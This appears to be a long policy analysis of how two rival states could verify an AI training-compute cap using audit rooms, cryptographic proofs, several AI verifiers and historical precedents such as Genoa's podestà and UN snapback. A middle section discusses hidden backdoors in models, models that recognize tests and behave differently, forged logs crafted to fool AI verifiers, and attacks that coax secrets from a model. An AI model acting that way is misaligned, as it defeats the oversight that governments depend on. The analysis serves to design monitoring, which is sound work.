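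The number of checks does not depend on how much computing A does, so B would need few checks even if A were a very large country. A run that reaches the cap needs 10,000 chips for about 116 days. If A had a million chips, the run would use 1 percent of its computing during that time, and 300 checks would have a 95 percent chance of catching it. But B would have to sample by computing time, because if it sampled by job, A could hide one enormous job among millions of tiny ones.

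The formula also assumes that the audit room detects every violation in the sample. If it detected only half of them, 3,000 checks would catch a violation rate of 0.1 percent only 78 percent of the time. No sample can include chips that A has kept out of the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden data centres as a separate problem and suggests looking for them partly through whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. B would therefore need its own spies and analysts even if the audit room worked perfectly.

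### Proofs that need no judge

Cryptography may eventually make the audit room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, A can convince B that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, A could prove that a particular model produced a particular answer without showing B the model.

Such a proof comes close to a verifier that can only verify, because the statement it proves has to be a precise formula. Nobody can broaden the formula's meaning afterwards, and no AI has to interpret it.

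The main obstacle is the amount of computing that proofs require. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, or about 108 proofs a day. Proving only a random sample of passes reduces the computing needed. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, enough for a 95 percent chance of detecting violations that occur in 0.028 percent of passes. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computing for a model 100 times larger. These proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips round their results as they calculate. Reproducing that rounding exactly inside a proof is still an open problem.

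Even a proof that took little computation would not help with a vague rule, such as one that leaves open whether two training sessions count as one run.

### How the audit room could outgrow the cap

Cankaya wants the audit software to be programmable, so that governments can change the rules without replacing the hardware. The room could also apply new software to old records, so a cheater would have to worry about detection methods that nobody has invented yet. These are good reasons, but a programmable system installed to check one rule could check almost any other. Cankaya also considers a limit on total operations too coarse to prevent covert development, so the proposed system would collect enough evidence to identify every individual computation.

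Suppose A and B install the system to check the cap. Two years later, B suspects that A's army is using a commercial model to plan operations. B already has the hashes, A still has the data, and the audit room has the computers, so B needs only a new program. With an information barrier, B would have needed a new machine. A could refuse to run the program, but that would look suspicious. The treaty could require A to delete its data after six months, which would limit what a new program could find but also how long a past violation stayed detectable.

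The audit room could also use inspector agents, which are AI systems that read the records and decide whether they show a violation. Cankaya describes one that studies readings such as power use and temperature to tell whether chips were training a model or running one. It returns a verdict with a confidence level and supporting evidence. Cankaya accepts that some questions, such as whether an output is evidence of a forbidden use, require judgment.

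Restricting the output is not enough here. An inspector agent that could return only "compliant" or "not compliant" would still decide cases the treaty leaves open, and the restriction would hide its reasoning from the states.

### Two signatures for every change

A and B could try to contain this growth by agreeing that nothing in the audit room may change until both have signed the change. The rule would cover the model, the prompt, the audit program, the permitted answers and the cut-off for suspicion. A small device would check the signatures and load only what both had signed. Cankaya notes that this check is simple enough for minimal hardware, even when the program it protects is very complex.

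The rule would work well against secret updates and against new interpretations that the AI's operators slipped into the software, but the states would still need to know what they were signing. Gloria Z suggests that, ideally, anyone who builds the program from its readable source code should get an identical file, so that neither side has to trust the other's copy.

Urgent repairs are harder. Suppose A discovers that the audit room is leaking its secrets to B, and B will not sign the repair. A must be able to close the room alone, but it could also invent a leak to escape inspection. Cankaya's design partly solves this by separating recording from auditing. The devices on the cables could keep sending hashes while the room was closed, and B could check the records for those weeks afterwards. But A could finish a forbidden run in 116 days, so the treaty should allow a closure of perhaps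 30 days and treat anything longer as a breach.

The rule is harder to apply when the tests have to be secret. Harack points out that a test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and that a state that knew the questions could train its model to pass. A would have to sign a program it could not read. Fixed outputs would limit how much the program could reveal, but A would not know what question the program was answering. Counting operations requires no secret tests, so A and B could enforce the rule strictly for the cap. If one of them later asked for a secret test, the other should recognize that agreeing would expand the mandate.

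Requiring two signatures would also not prevent the verifier's powers from growing in ways that both governments accept, perhaps reluctantly after a scare. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralize information and power, and advise caution with any verification tool that could also enforce. They suggest requiring several parties to approve each enforcement action. A and B could go further by not connecting the audit room to anything that can switch off a chip. To give it that power, they would then have to install new equipment as well as sign a new program, which would be much harder to do without public debate.

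Finally, the software's effects can change even though the signatures freeze its code. As Gloria Z explains, a chip can show which code it is running, but not that the code follows the agreed policy. If A's companies invented a new training method, the frozen AI would still have to decide whether the cap covered it.

### Can anyone check what the AI is aiming for?

Engineers from both states could read an ordinary program line by line, but an AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read that way. The engineers would have to infer the model's aims from its behaviour or its internal computations, and neither method is reliable yet.

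A developer could hide harmful behaviour in a model, and Cankaya lists detecting such backdoors as an open research question. Testing is also difficult because models can sometimes recognize a test. If a new version of the AI misbehaved less often in tests than the old one, but also said more often that it was being tested, A and B could not tell whether it was better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

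Under a treaty, random checks of A's records work because A cannot tell which ones B will choose. But if the AI can recognize a test, 3,000 perfect test results are weak evidence of how it will treat a real case. A and B could hide invented violations among real records. That would make the tests harder to spot, but probably not impossible.

The two states also cannot simply train the right aims into the model, because training that corrects one fault may make a related one worse. Duddu and He found this in a test where a model answered questions using a private database. Their training cut the success rate of hostile questions from 99 percent to 23 percent. But the success rate of questions that coaxed the model into describing a secret or spelling it out rose from 67 percent to 89 percent. The second AI, which checked the answers, then removed most of these leaks.

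If A and B trained their AI on sample treaty disputes, it might judge similar disputes well but misjudge an unfamiliar one. They would miss this problem if they tested the AI only on disputes like the samples.

A model with no memory, no network connection and only two possible answers has few ways to pursue an aim of its own. It could still favour one side, for instance by approving every log it recognized as that side's. The states could make this harder by converting all records to a common format, and they could test for it by submitting the same log under each country's name.

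A and B could also keep the AI out of the audit room for most of the work. They could ask an AI to write a program that counts operations, since even the old model that Shumailov and colleagues tested was better at writing a checking program than at doing the check. Engineers from both countries would read and sign the program, and nothing else would run in the room. It could flag unclear cases and leave them to the governments. But it would miss any form of cheating that its designers had not foreseen, which is a large part of why Cankaya wanted a programmable system.

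## Would several competing verifiers keep any one from becoming indispensable?

If A and B have only one verifier, it is hard to dismiss, even if all it can do is verify. They could therefore appoint several. If one went wrong, they could drop it and rely on the rest, instead of going without monitoring while they rebuilt their own. Several verifiers might also catch each other's mistakes, but the evidence for that is weaker than one might expect.

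### Who inspected in the past

Rivals that sign arms control treaties with each other have nearly always inspected each other themselves. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses an Uppsala University database to cover 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015. In two-party agreements, the parties inspected each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. Agreements with more than two parties assigned almost half of their mechanisms to an international body.

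Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that two states can manage mutual inspections, but a treaty with many members would need hundreds.

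International bodies ran only about a fifth of all the mechanisms, but treaties gave them 9 of the 13 for challenge inspections, which a state demands when it suspects a breach. Governments may prefer international bodies for these inspections because a rival finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

This suggests that A and B would use their own inspectors for routine checks and might want an outside body for accusations. But Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backed the suspect, and A and B are both great powers. They propose letting anomalies in computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no reluctant government has to make the accusation. But that would also let the verifier decide when to open a case.

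The data cannot support much more than this. Mechanisms in the same treaty are not independent evidence, and American and Soviet negotiators often reused what had worked before. Classifying three of the nine challenge mechanisms differently would have eliminated the majority. The figures also show what treaties provided for, not how well it worked, and they exclude every agreement that failed because the rivals could not agree on an inspector.

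### Two agencies in Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have combined mutual inspection with an outside body for more than thirty years. In 1991, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Argentines inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians inspect Argentine ones. Each country names two of the governing commission's four members and fills half of the twelve posts in the secretariat, where the top two officials swap jobs every year. ABACC carried out 119 inspections in 2025.

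The IAEA inspects the same sites as ABACC under a four-party treaty. The *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, partly through its own measurements. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, the two agencies are supposed to draw independent conclusions.

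The evidence ABACC and the IAEA use is much less independent than their conclusions. Under the treaty, they are supposed to avoid duplicating work, and ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection reports. They also take samples together from the same randomly chosen items. This helps each agency catch the other's measurement errors, but if a country kept a container off the list of items to be sampled, both would miss it. The IAEA's treaty with the two countries also lapses if the countries' own agreement ends, so the IAEA could not simply carry on if they abandoned mutual inspection.

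The arrangement has worked in routine use. But neither agency is known to have accused either country of diverting nuclear material, so nobody has seen what would happen if one agency did and the other disagreed.

### A draft for the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also published Cankaya's design, has drafted a treaty that would keep national verification alongside a new technical body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 operations and monitoring those above 10^22. The technical body would track chips and coordinate inspections. The United States and China would each verify compliance separately through their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give both countries everything it learned,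 unfiltered.

This should make the technical body easy to replace. Both governments would hold its data and employ people who could read it, and either could veto its decisions. The body also could not easily manipulate them by choosing what to report.

But unfiltered sharing gives up the secrecy that made an AI verifier attractive. A and B could restore some of it by having several sealed AIs, rather than the two governments, read the records, though each extra AI would give spies another target. If spies had a 5 percent chance of breaking into any one verifier in a year, and the break-ins were independent, they would have about a 14 percent chance of breaking into at least one of three.

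### How much safer are three verifiers than one?

Suppose each of three verifiers gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and A and B follow the majority. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two verifiers err or when all three do:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The panel is wrong in 2.8 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for a single verifier. But if the three always err together, the panel is also wrong 10 percent of the time, and A and B have paid for two extra verifiers that don't reduce errors.

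Real verifiers would fall somewhere in between. Let c be the share of cases in which all three behave as one, so that they are all right or all wrong. In the rest, they err independently. The chance of a wrong majority is then:

0.1 × c + 0.028 × (1 − c)

In this simple model, c is also the correlation between any two verifiers' errors. So the value of a second and third AI depends largely on how often different models make mistakes on the same cases, which researchers have begun to measure.

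### Different models, similar mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Better verifiers could therefore be less independent.

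If verifiers can answer only "compliant" or "not compliant", any two that are wrong about the same case will give the same answer, so it matters how often their errors overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies, including China's Alibaba and DeepSeek. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

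The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that would carry the same information, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

A and B would never get more than about 2.6 votes, however many such models they added. All nine models were wrong on 5.1 percent of the questions, and the panel did no better than its best member. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. That makes the test more relevant to unclear treaty terms, which also have more than one defensible reading.

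Putting 0.39 into the simple model shows how much of the benefit A and B would lose:

| Verifiers, each wrong 10% of the time | Wrong majority if errors are independent | Wrong majority if c = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 4.0% |

Even these figures may be too hopeful, because correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent, more than twice the 2.3 percent predicted from the pairwise correlations. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate is quite uncertain.

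Choosing models from different families helps less than it seems to. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined how 15 models represented true and false claims internally. It found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' internal representations, that share rose slightly.

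Their formula explains why. If two verifiers each have an error rate of p and their errors have a correlation of r, both are wrong in this share of cases:

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p at 10 percent, lowering r from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Halving each verifier's error rate instead would reduce them to 2.0 percent. A and B would therefore do better to choose the two most accurate verifiers they can find than to insist on one from each country, although they may want one from each for reasons of trust.

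Gorbett and colleagues also describe an easy check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. A and B could ask each verifier separately whether a run exceeded the cap and whether it stayed within the cap. A verifier that answers yes to both must have made a mistake. The check would miss a verifier whose answers were consistent but wrong.

These studies all measure average performance on fixed sets of questions, but a cheat would look for the exceptions. As with a single AI, A could try descriptions of a forbidden run on test copies until one fooled all three. Three models that read the same forged log would probably all accept it, just as the three sets of computers in Cankaya's audit room could all repeat a calculation correctly and still get its meaning wrong. A and B could protect themselves better by giving the verifiers different kinds of evidence. One could read computing logs,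 another could measure power use, and human inspectors could count chips.

### The warning from credit ratings

Several verifiers can also become indispensable as a group. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975, American regulators began writing the ratings of recognized agencies into their rules. Those rules came to govern what many banks, insurers and investment funds could hold, so investors who distrusted the ratings often had to use them anyway.

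Before the 2008 financial crisis, all three agencies gave their top grade to huge numbers of securities built from American mortgages. They relied on similar data and thought house prices were unlikely to fall across the whole country at once. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. A second or third opinion gave investors little protection because the agencies had all underestimated how many borrowers could default together. Chen compares the shared failures of AI models to a similar problem in pricing bundles of loans.

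Competition probably made the ratings worse. The companies that sold the bonds paid for the ratings, and could ask several agencies for a preliminary opinion before hiring the most generous. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that as Fitch gained market share, its two larger rivals' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults.

In 2010, Congress told regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules, but the same three firms still dominate the market. A and B could face the same problem if other countries' export rules required a clean report from two of three approved verifiers. B could then dismiss any one verifier, but it would still need the other two unless those rules also accepted a national inspectorate's findings.

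### Picking the kindest, and collusion

Suppose a company in A has broken the cap. It may send its records to all three verifiers and show B only the best result, so it needs just one mistaken clearance. A single verifier would clear it by mistake in 10 percent of cases. If errors are independent, at least one of the three would do so in 1 − 0.9³, or 27 percent of cases. Independent errors therefore help a company that can choose which result to show, even though they make a majority vote more reliable.

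The verifiers might also differ openly about what the treaty means. In the earlier example, A's project broke the cap under the broad reading of "train" but not under the narrow one. If A's companies could choose their verifier, they would pick one that used the narrow reading, and the others would lose business until they adopted it too.

Nuclear trade offers a mild example of such a choice. Brazil has declined the wider inspections of the IAEA's Additional Protocol. But since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear export rules, has accepted the four-party treaty as politically equivalent to the protocol, according to Cyber Policy Portal. This shows that a state with two recognized arrangements can keep the one it prefers, though it doesn't show that ABACC is lenient.

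States A and B could prevent most shopping for favorable verifiers by assigning verifiers by lot, paying them from a common fund and giving both governments every result. Letting B choose A's verifier would work less well, because B would pick the harshest.

Collusion is harder to prevent. ABACC's inspectors work in the nuclear industries of their own countries, so an Argentine who inspects a Brazilian plant knows that Brazilians will inspect Argentina's plants. Both sides could quietly agree to be lenient, which is a good reason for the IAEA to inspect as well. The companies behind A's and B's verifiers could similarly agree not to expose each other's errors, and a conspirator needs to control only two of three verifiers to have a majority.

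The treaty could require each verifier to commit to its answer before seeing the others', and pay a reward to any that proves another wrong. This would stop simple copying, but two models with similar training could still reach the same convenient answer without communicating.

### Who breaks the tie?

Two rivals, A and B, would most naturally appoint one verifier each. But if A's verifier always clears A and B's always finds A in violation, the two governments have to add a neutral third to break the tie. The third then decides every case alone, so the panel has the same 10 percent error rate as that verifier. The governments again depend on a single verifier while paying for three.

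This problem arises in the four-party treaty's rules on disputes. The two countries and ABACC name two arbitrators, the IAEA names two, and those four elect a chair. If they cannot agree within thirty days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. Three votes are enough for a binding decision, so the chair decides whenever the others split evenly. But each dispute gets its own tribunal, so a chair has little chance to build lasting power.

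The treaty also bars the tribunal from reviewing the most serious finding the IAEA's Board of Governors can make, which is that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. The two agencies may draw independent conclusions, but the Board's decision on this question is final.

A and B could draw a new tie-breaker by lot for each case, so that no single verifier would build up a body of rulings. But if the pool contained only AI models that shared many of their errors, different models might often give the same answer. Human arbitrators would add more variety but would be slower.

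Scher and colleagues put a time limit on a similar power. The head of their technical body could change the training limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it. A and B could make a tie-breaker's ruling expire in the same way, provided that the tie-breaker could not reissue the ruling once it lapsed.

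### Sending disagreements back to the governments

A and B might do without a tie-breaker and have their governments settle every disagreement between verifiers. The final decision would stay with the governments, but they could face far too many disagreements. Three independent verifiers that each err 10 percent of the time would disagree in 27 percent of cases. If companies sent them 1,000 questions a week, 270 would go to a joint commission that might settle five. Even verifiers that erred only 1 percent of the time would send the commission about 30 a week.

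When all the verifiers make the same mistake, they agree, which reduces that number but hides the mistake from the governments. A and B would therefore still need to recheck a random sample of the unanimous findings.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, if B suspected A of breaking the treaty, A would have five days to explain itself. B could then turn to a council on which, at first, only the two great powers sit. The council acts by consensus, so A could block both a challenge inspection and a finding that it had broken the treaty. B's last resort would be a "Protective Action", which it could take alone and which might include sabotaging or bombing A's data centres. The draft avoids creating a ruler, but a deadlock could end in the kind of conflict the treaty was meant to prevent.

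Returning a dispute to the governments works much better when the treaty makes waiting safe. Under the same draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written approval before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations can begin. If they disagree, the run does not start, so nobody needs to break the tie. Either side could obstruct the other out of spite, but it would have to expect the same in return.

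Waiting does not help once A has finished a forbidden run, because the model already exists. A and B could agree in advance on how B may respond. For instance, if B's own verifier and a neutral one both find a breach, B might be allowed one run of the same size. B would not need A's consent or anyone's ruling, and the response would be far milder than an air strike. But with error rates of 10 percent and a correlation of 0.39, about 4.5 percent of innocent runs would be wrongly flagged by both verifiers. If A carried out ten large runs a year, B would gain an undeserved exemption roughly once every two years.

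## Which political and legal limits have kept appointed brokers in check?

In 1194, the Italian port of Genoa handed its government to an outsider. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had been fighting on and off for thirty years for control of the city. The outsider, called a podestà, usually served for one year, judging disputes and commanding a small force of his own. An agent of the German emperor had proposed the office, but when the first podestà died on campaign, the Genoese chose the next one without asking the emperor. The system lasted until 1339, and no podestà tried to seize the city.

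### Strong enough to tip a fight

*Building a State*, by the economic historian Avner Greif, explains the podestà's success with a model in which he is weaker than either clan. If one clan attacks the other, he helps the victim, but only if it fights back. The victim fights back because it can count on his help, and the prospect of facing both deters either clan from attacking. This works only while the clans are roughly equal in strength, since he cannot rescue a very weak one.

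His weakness also made him hard to bribe. Suppose his wage is 10 and one clan offers him 20 to help it destroy the other. After winning, that clan could refuse to pay, and he could force it to pay no more than it would cost to fight him off. If that cost is 6, he does better to refuse the offer and collect his wage. If he had enough soldiers to raise that cost to 15, he would take the bribe.

Genoa's terms of office helped keep its podestàs in check. A council whose members came from different parts of the city chose each podestà. Neither he nor his close relatives could marry, trade, buy property or socialize in Genoa. The city paid him well, but only if no clan dominated it when his term ended. He then had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. After that, he had to leave and stay away for several years. He also had a reputation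 to protect, because many other cities hired podestàs.

Historians have offered simpler explanations, either that the podestà was just a professional administrator or that his soldiers imposed peace. Greif objects that the first cannot explain why the clans had failed to cooperate without him, and the second cannot explain why he never took over. Both objections are good, and the rules of the office fit Greif's model closely. But he built the model to explain Genoa, so the fit is not an independent test.

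The system eventually failed because the clans never disarmed. As Genoa grew richer, a clan had more to gain by seizing it, while the punishment for trying stayed about the same. In the two centuries after 1339, the city had 39 revolts and civil wars.

### Where the office became a lordship

In other cities, powerful families took over the office or a similar one. Pisa's first podestà served for nine years, and a local clan then controlled the post until a war in 1237. Mastino della Scala, from a Veronese family, served as podestà of Verona and then, in 1262, became its captain of the people, a related office. His brother later held the captaincy for life, and the family ruled until 1387. In Milan, Matteo Visconti became captain of the people in 1287, and his family ruled the city, with interruptions, until 1447.

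The men who became lords of Verona and Milan had local followers and long or renewable terms. By contrast, a Genoese podestà who refused to leave would have had only the soldiers he had brought. Verona and Milan also had rules, but the people who should have enforced them were often the lord's allies or afraid of him. *Constraining Elites* (Smith and Al-Bawwab, 2016) makes a similar point about Venice, where term limits and oaths held because members of the elite had reasons to monitor one another.

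A and B have one advantage over Verona, because if the AI is biased, the state it disadvantages will want to enforce the rules against it. But they should worry about the AI gaining a local following, because if thousands of companies, insurers and customs officers in both countries relied on its rulings, many of them would oppose replacing it.

### Mandates that run out

Expiry dates did not stop the UN Interim Force in Lebanon from lasting 47 years or gaining new tasks. The Security Council created the force in 1978 to confirm that Israel had withdrawn from Lebanon, and kept renewing its fixed-term mandate. In 2006 the Council also assigned it to monitor a truce, and in 2024 the force joined the body overseeing another truce.

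The need to renew the mandate made the mission easy to end. In August 2025, the Council extended the mandate "for a final time", until 31 December 2026. The vote was unanimous, but the United Nations' *Unanimously Adopting Resolution 2790 (2025), Security Council Extends Mandate* (2025) records that several members had reservations. The United States said it would never support another extension, and China regretted "the stubborn insistence of a permanent member". Because the mandate would lapse without a new resolution, an American veto was enough to end it. If the mandate had run until the Council voted to stop it, any other permanent member could have used its veto to keep the mission going.

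Lebanon still wanted the UN peacekeepers to stay. A month before the deadline, there was no plan for what would follow, according to ABC News' *UN peacekeepers are preparing to leave southern Lebanon* (2026). About 11,000 people in Israeli-occupied areas depended on the peacekeepers to escort the convoys that connected them with the rest of the country.

An expiring mandate would limit an AI as well as it limits peacekeepers, provided that A and B do not let renewal become routine. They could require each legislature to vote on each renewal after seeing how well its own analysts did in the latest exit drill.

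They would also need a longer notice period. The force in Lebanon had 16 months between the decision and the end of its operations. If B needed five years to rebuild its monitoring, 16 months of continued service from the AI would still leave it with no monitoring for 44 months. At the yearly risk of 3 used earlier, B's total risk would be 11, compared with 15 if the AI stopped at once. The notice period should therefore depend on how long the slower state needs to rebuild.

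### Money, staff and the power to change the rules

A government that pays much of an organization's budget can demand changes in how it works. In 1985, the United States paid a quarter of the UN's regular budget, and Congress voted to withhold part of that money until large contributors got more say over spending. The next year, the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget, which in practice gave the largest contributors something close to a veto.

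Control over appointments can stop a body from working. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, so did the mandate for a panel of experts to monitor them. But the Security Council must appoint the experts by consensus, and it went a year without appointing any, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

A state can use these powers to protect itself from a monitor that is doing its job. Russia vetoed the renewal of a panel of experts on North Korea in 2024, after the panel had documented Russia's own violations (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). If A could cut off the AI's funding at any time, it would probably do so just after the AI caught it cheating. A and B could prevent this by each paying two years' costs in advance into an account that neither can empty alone.

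The other limit is that a body cannot enlarge its own powers. In Genoa, a council had to approve any change to the podestà's rules. The European Court of Justice enforced a similar limit in 1996, when it found that the European Community could not join the European Convention on Human Rights under a clause that let it take action its treaty had not foreseen. The Court said the clause did not allow the Community to go beyond the treaty's general framework. The governments had to amend the treaty, and the amendment took effect in 2009.

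The Court had its own reasons to be strict, since joining the convention would have placed it under the court in Strasbourg. It had also been much less strict in the 1960s, when it gave European law precedence over national law although no clause provided for it. The effectiveness of a bar on self-amendment therefore depends on the body that interprets it. If A and B's AI decided whether its own new reading of "train" was an amendment, the bar would do little. A human tribunal should decide that, and the AI should have no part in choosing its members.

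### Who has to agree to stop a decision

Suppose the AI rules against A, and a council of A, B and three neutral countries can stop the ruling. A always votes to stop it and B always votes to keep it. Each neutral country votes to stop a mistaken ruling 80 percent of the time and a correct one 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The result depends heavily on who has to agree:

| Needed to stop the ruling | Mistaken rulings stopped | Correct rulings stopped |
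|---|---|---|
| A alone | 100% | 100% |
| Both A and B | 0% | 0% |
| Any three of the five | 90% | 10% |

If state A can block a ruling alone, the AI is only an adviser. If both states must agree to block it, the winner refuses and every ruling stands, as happened with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body. The AI then comes close to being a ruler. Under majority rule, A has to persuade two of the three neutral countries to block the ruling.

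Neutral countries may not vote on the merits when a great power is involved. If one of the three depended on A and always voted with it, A would need only one of the other two to stop a ruling, and could stop 36 percent of the correct ones. A and B might reduce this problem by choosing the neutral countries by lot for each case and keeping their votes secret.

### The sanctions that nobody could veto

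The Security Council used an unusual version of this rule for Iran. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and Resolution 2231 provided for lifting the UN's sanctions. If Iran broke the deal, restoring them would normally have required a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. The negotiators wanted a way round that, as Just Security explains, so they reversed the question on which the Council would vote. The procedure, known as snapback, had four steps:

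1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return automatically.

A permanent member could veto the continuation of sanctions relief for Iran, and no one could veto the return of sanctions because it required no resolution. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) therefore calls the mechanism a "reverse veto".

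Britain, France and Germany notified the Council on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to continue the relief, nine voted against and two abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A week later, the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Nine votes are the minimum needed to pass a resolution, but if the same nine members had voted for new sanctions under the normal rules, Russia or China could have vetoed them.

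Russia and China refused to accept the result. A Russian diplomat denied that snapback had happened or ever would, according to RFE/RL (2025). In June 2026, the two countries tried to stop the Council from discussing the sanctions. They lost the vote 11 to 2 and could not veto the discussion because the question was procedural. The American delegate complained that two members were also blocking a report from the sanctions committee (United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*).

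On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the Iran sanctions expert panel's mandate, although 11 Security Council members supported it. Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had finished with the issue, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

The clause removed the veto over the return of sanctions but not over the decisions needed to enforce them. Before the sanctions returned, an analyst at an American think tank told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. Snapback has failed that test, but the test seems a little harsh, since governments that accept the sanctions can enforce them without a panel, and the EU restored its own measures within days. Still, if A and B want an automatic penalty,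 they should make its funding and staffing automatic too.

Even an automatic clause needs someone to decide whether a state has triggered it properly. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and tried to use snapback in August 2020. The remaining parties argued that it had lost the right to do so, and the UN secretary-general declined to act because of the uncertainty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). In 2025, Russia and China again disputed the trigger, but this time the UN's staff treated the sanctions as restored and put the sanctions list back online. The staff had to choose between two readings of a resolution that gave them no explicit power to settle such a dispute.

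Snapback was also a blunt threat. The Europeans had offered to postpone it if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. Once they had used it, they had no larger penalty of the same kind left. The penalty was meant to support the inspections, but it gave Iran another reason to restrict them. Iran responded by moving to suspend its latest agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*.

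A and B should copy the Iran deal's division of roles, in which inspectors reported and governments decided whether to start penalties. But the Iran clause required no proof beyond a government's stated belief that Iran had broken the deal. A and B could require both a finding by the AI and a notification by the injured state before any penalty began. Then neither a mistake by the AI nor bad faith by B would be enough to start a penalty. Penalties could also start small and grow if the breach continued.

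### What carries over from a podestà to an AI

Some of the podestà's terms of appointment worked because he wanted money and another job. An AI doesn't want either in the ordinary sense, so the two states would have to apply those terms to the company that runs it.

| Limit on the podestà | Why it restrained him | Closest equivalent for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| One-year term | He lost his power and left the city | Replacing the model, and not with a near copy |
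| Pay at the end | He wanted the money | Withholding part of the operator's fee until after an audit |
| Audit before leaving | The auditors could fine him | Rerunning a sample of past cases and fining the operator |
| No local ties | He had no family or business to favour | Barring the operator from other contracts with either government |
| Reputation | He wanted other cities to hire him | Letting other treaties' members see the operator's record |

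The term limit needs the most care. A podestà could not pass his habits and loyalties on to his successor, but engineers might train the new model on the old one's rulings or start from a copy of it. A and B would then have replaced the AI in name only. They could avoid this by giving the next contract to a different developer and keeping the old rulings out of the new model's training data, though rulings would then be less consistent from one term to the next.

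The audit might work better on an AI than on a human official. Genoa's auditors had fifteen days and could not ask a podestà to judge past cases again with the names changed. A and B's auditors could run this test on a frozen model. They could take a thousand old cases from the sealed records, swap the two countries' names and count how many rulings changed.

An AI could need a new key from each state every month to keep running. If either state withheld its key, the AI would stop without a fight. Genoa had no close equivalent to these joint keys. The podestà needed the council's approval to change the rules, but he kept his soldiers even if the council was unhappy with him. Joint keys would work only if the technical limits on the system held and nobody had a second copy of it. A cheating state could also withhold its key to switch off its inspector, so the time limit on closing the audit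 room should apply to withholding keys too.

### Could a weak broker restrain a great power?

A broker without force has sometimes helped change a great power's behaviour. In 2003, after trade judges in Geneva ruled against American tariffs on steel, the European Union prepared duties on about $2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs that December. The judges could not make him do it, but they tipped the dispute in the EU's favour, much as a podestà would, by giving it legal cover to retaliate.

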